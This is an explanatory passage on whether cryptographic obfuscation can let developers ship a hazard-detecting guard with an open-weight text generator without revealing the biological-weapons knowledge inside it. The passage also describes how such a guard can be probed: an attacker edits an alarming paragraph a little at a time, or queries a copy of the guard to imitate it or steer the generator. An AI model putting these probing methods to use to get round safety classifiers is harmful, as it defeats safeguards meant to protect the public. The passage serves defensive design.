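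The developer might instead try to obfuscate the guard, which means rewriting the program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. If this were possible, a developer could publish a guard alongside an open-weight generator without revealing the hazardous knowledge it contains.

Some very narrow programs can recognize a secret input without revealing it to people who read their code. The simplest is a point function, which returns yes for one secret input and no for everything else. A password checker can store a hash of the password, then hash each attempt and compare the two. If the password is too hard to guess, reading the program doesn't reveal it.

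*One Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2022) uses a more flexible version to help people recover digital wallets. A user's picture is converted to a string of bits, and the program accepts any string that differs from the original in fewer than a set number of places. The program hides the original string from anyone who doesn't already have a close match, but reconstructs it exactly for anyone who enters one. This is useful for wallet recovery but could be dangerous in a hazard detector, because an attacker with a nearly correct entry would get the correct one.

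Both examples are evasive functions, which return "no" for almost every input, so a person who doesn't know the secret has little chance of finding an input that returns "yes". A guard against biological weapons isn't evasive, because anyone can get a "yes" by writing an alarming paragraph on the subject. They can then change the paragraph a little at a time to see which parts affect the result.

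*One Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* describes obfuscation of general programs as either impossible or, despite major progress, ineffective in practice. No practical method appears to work for a classifier with billions of parameters that judges meaning. Even perfect obfuscation would hide only the guard's internal workings, so someone with a copy could still query it without limit and use the answers to imitate it or steer a generator.

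Cryptography could still protect one part of the two-model design, the check for known hazardous documents. A filtered generator is most dangerous when a user supplies such a document, and many users would presumably paste in a published paper word for word. A developer could split known hazardous documents into short runs of words and hide them in a SecureDNA-style database. A hospital that runs an open-weight generator on its own computers could then check uploads against the database without showing them to the developer or seeing the database's contents. The check would miss paraphrased or translated text, so the hospital would still need a guard that can classify text by its meaning. The developer could protect that guard's knowledge only by keeping the guard on the developer's own servers.
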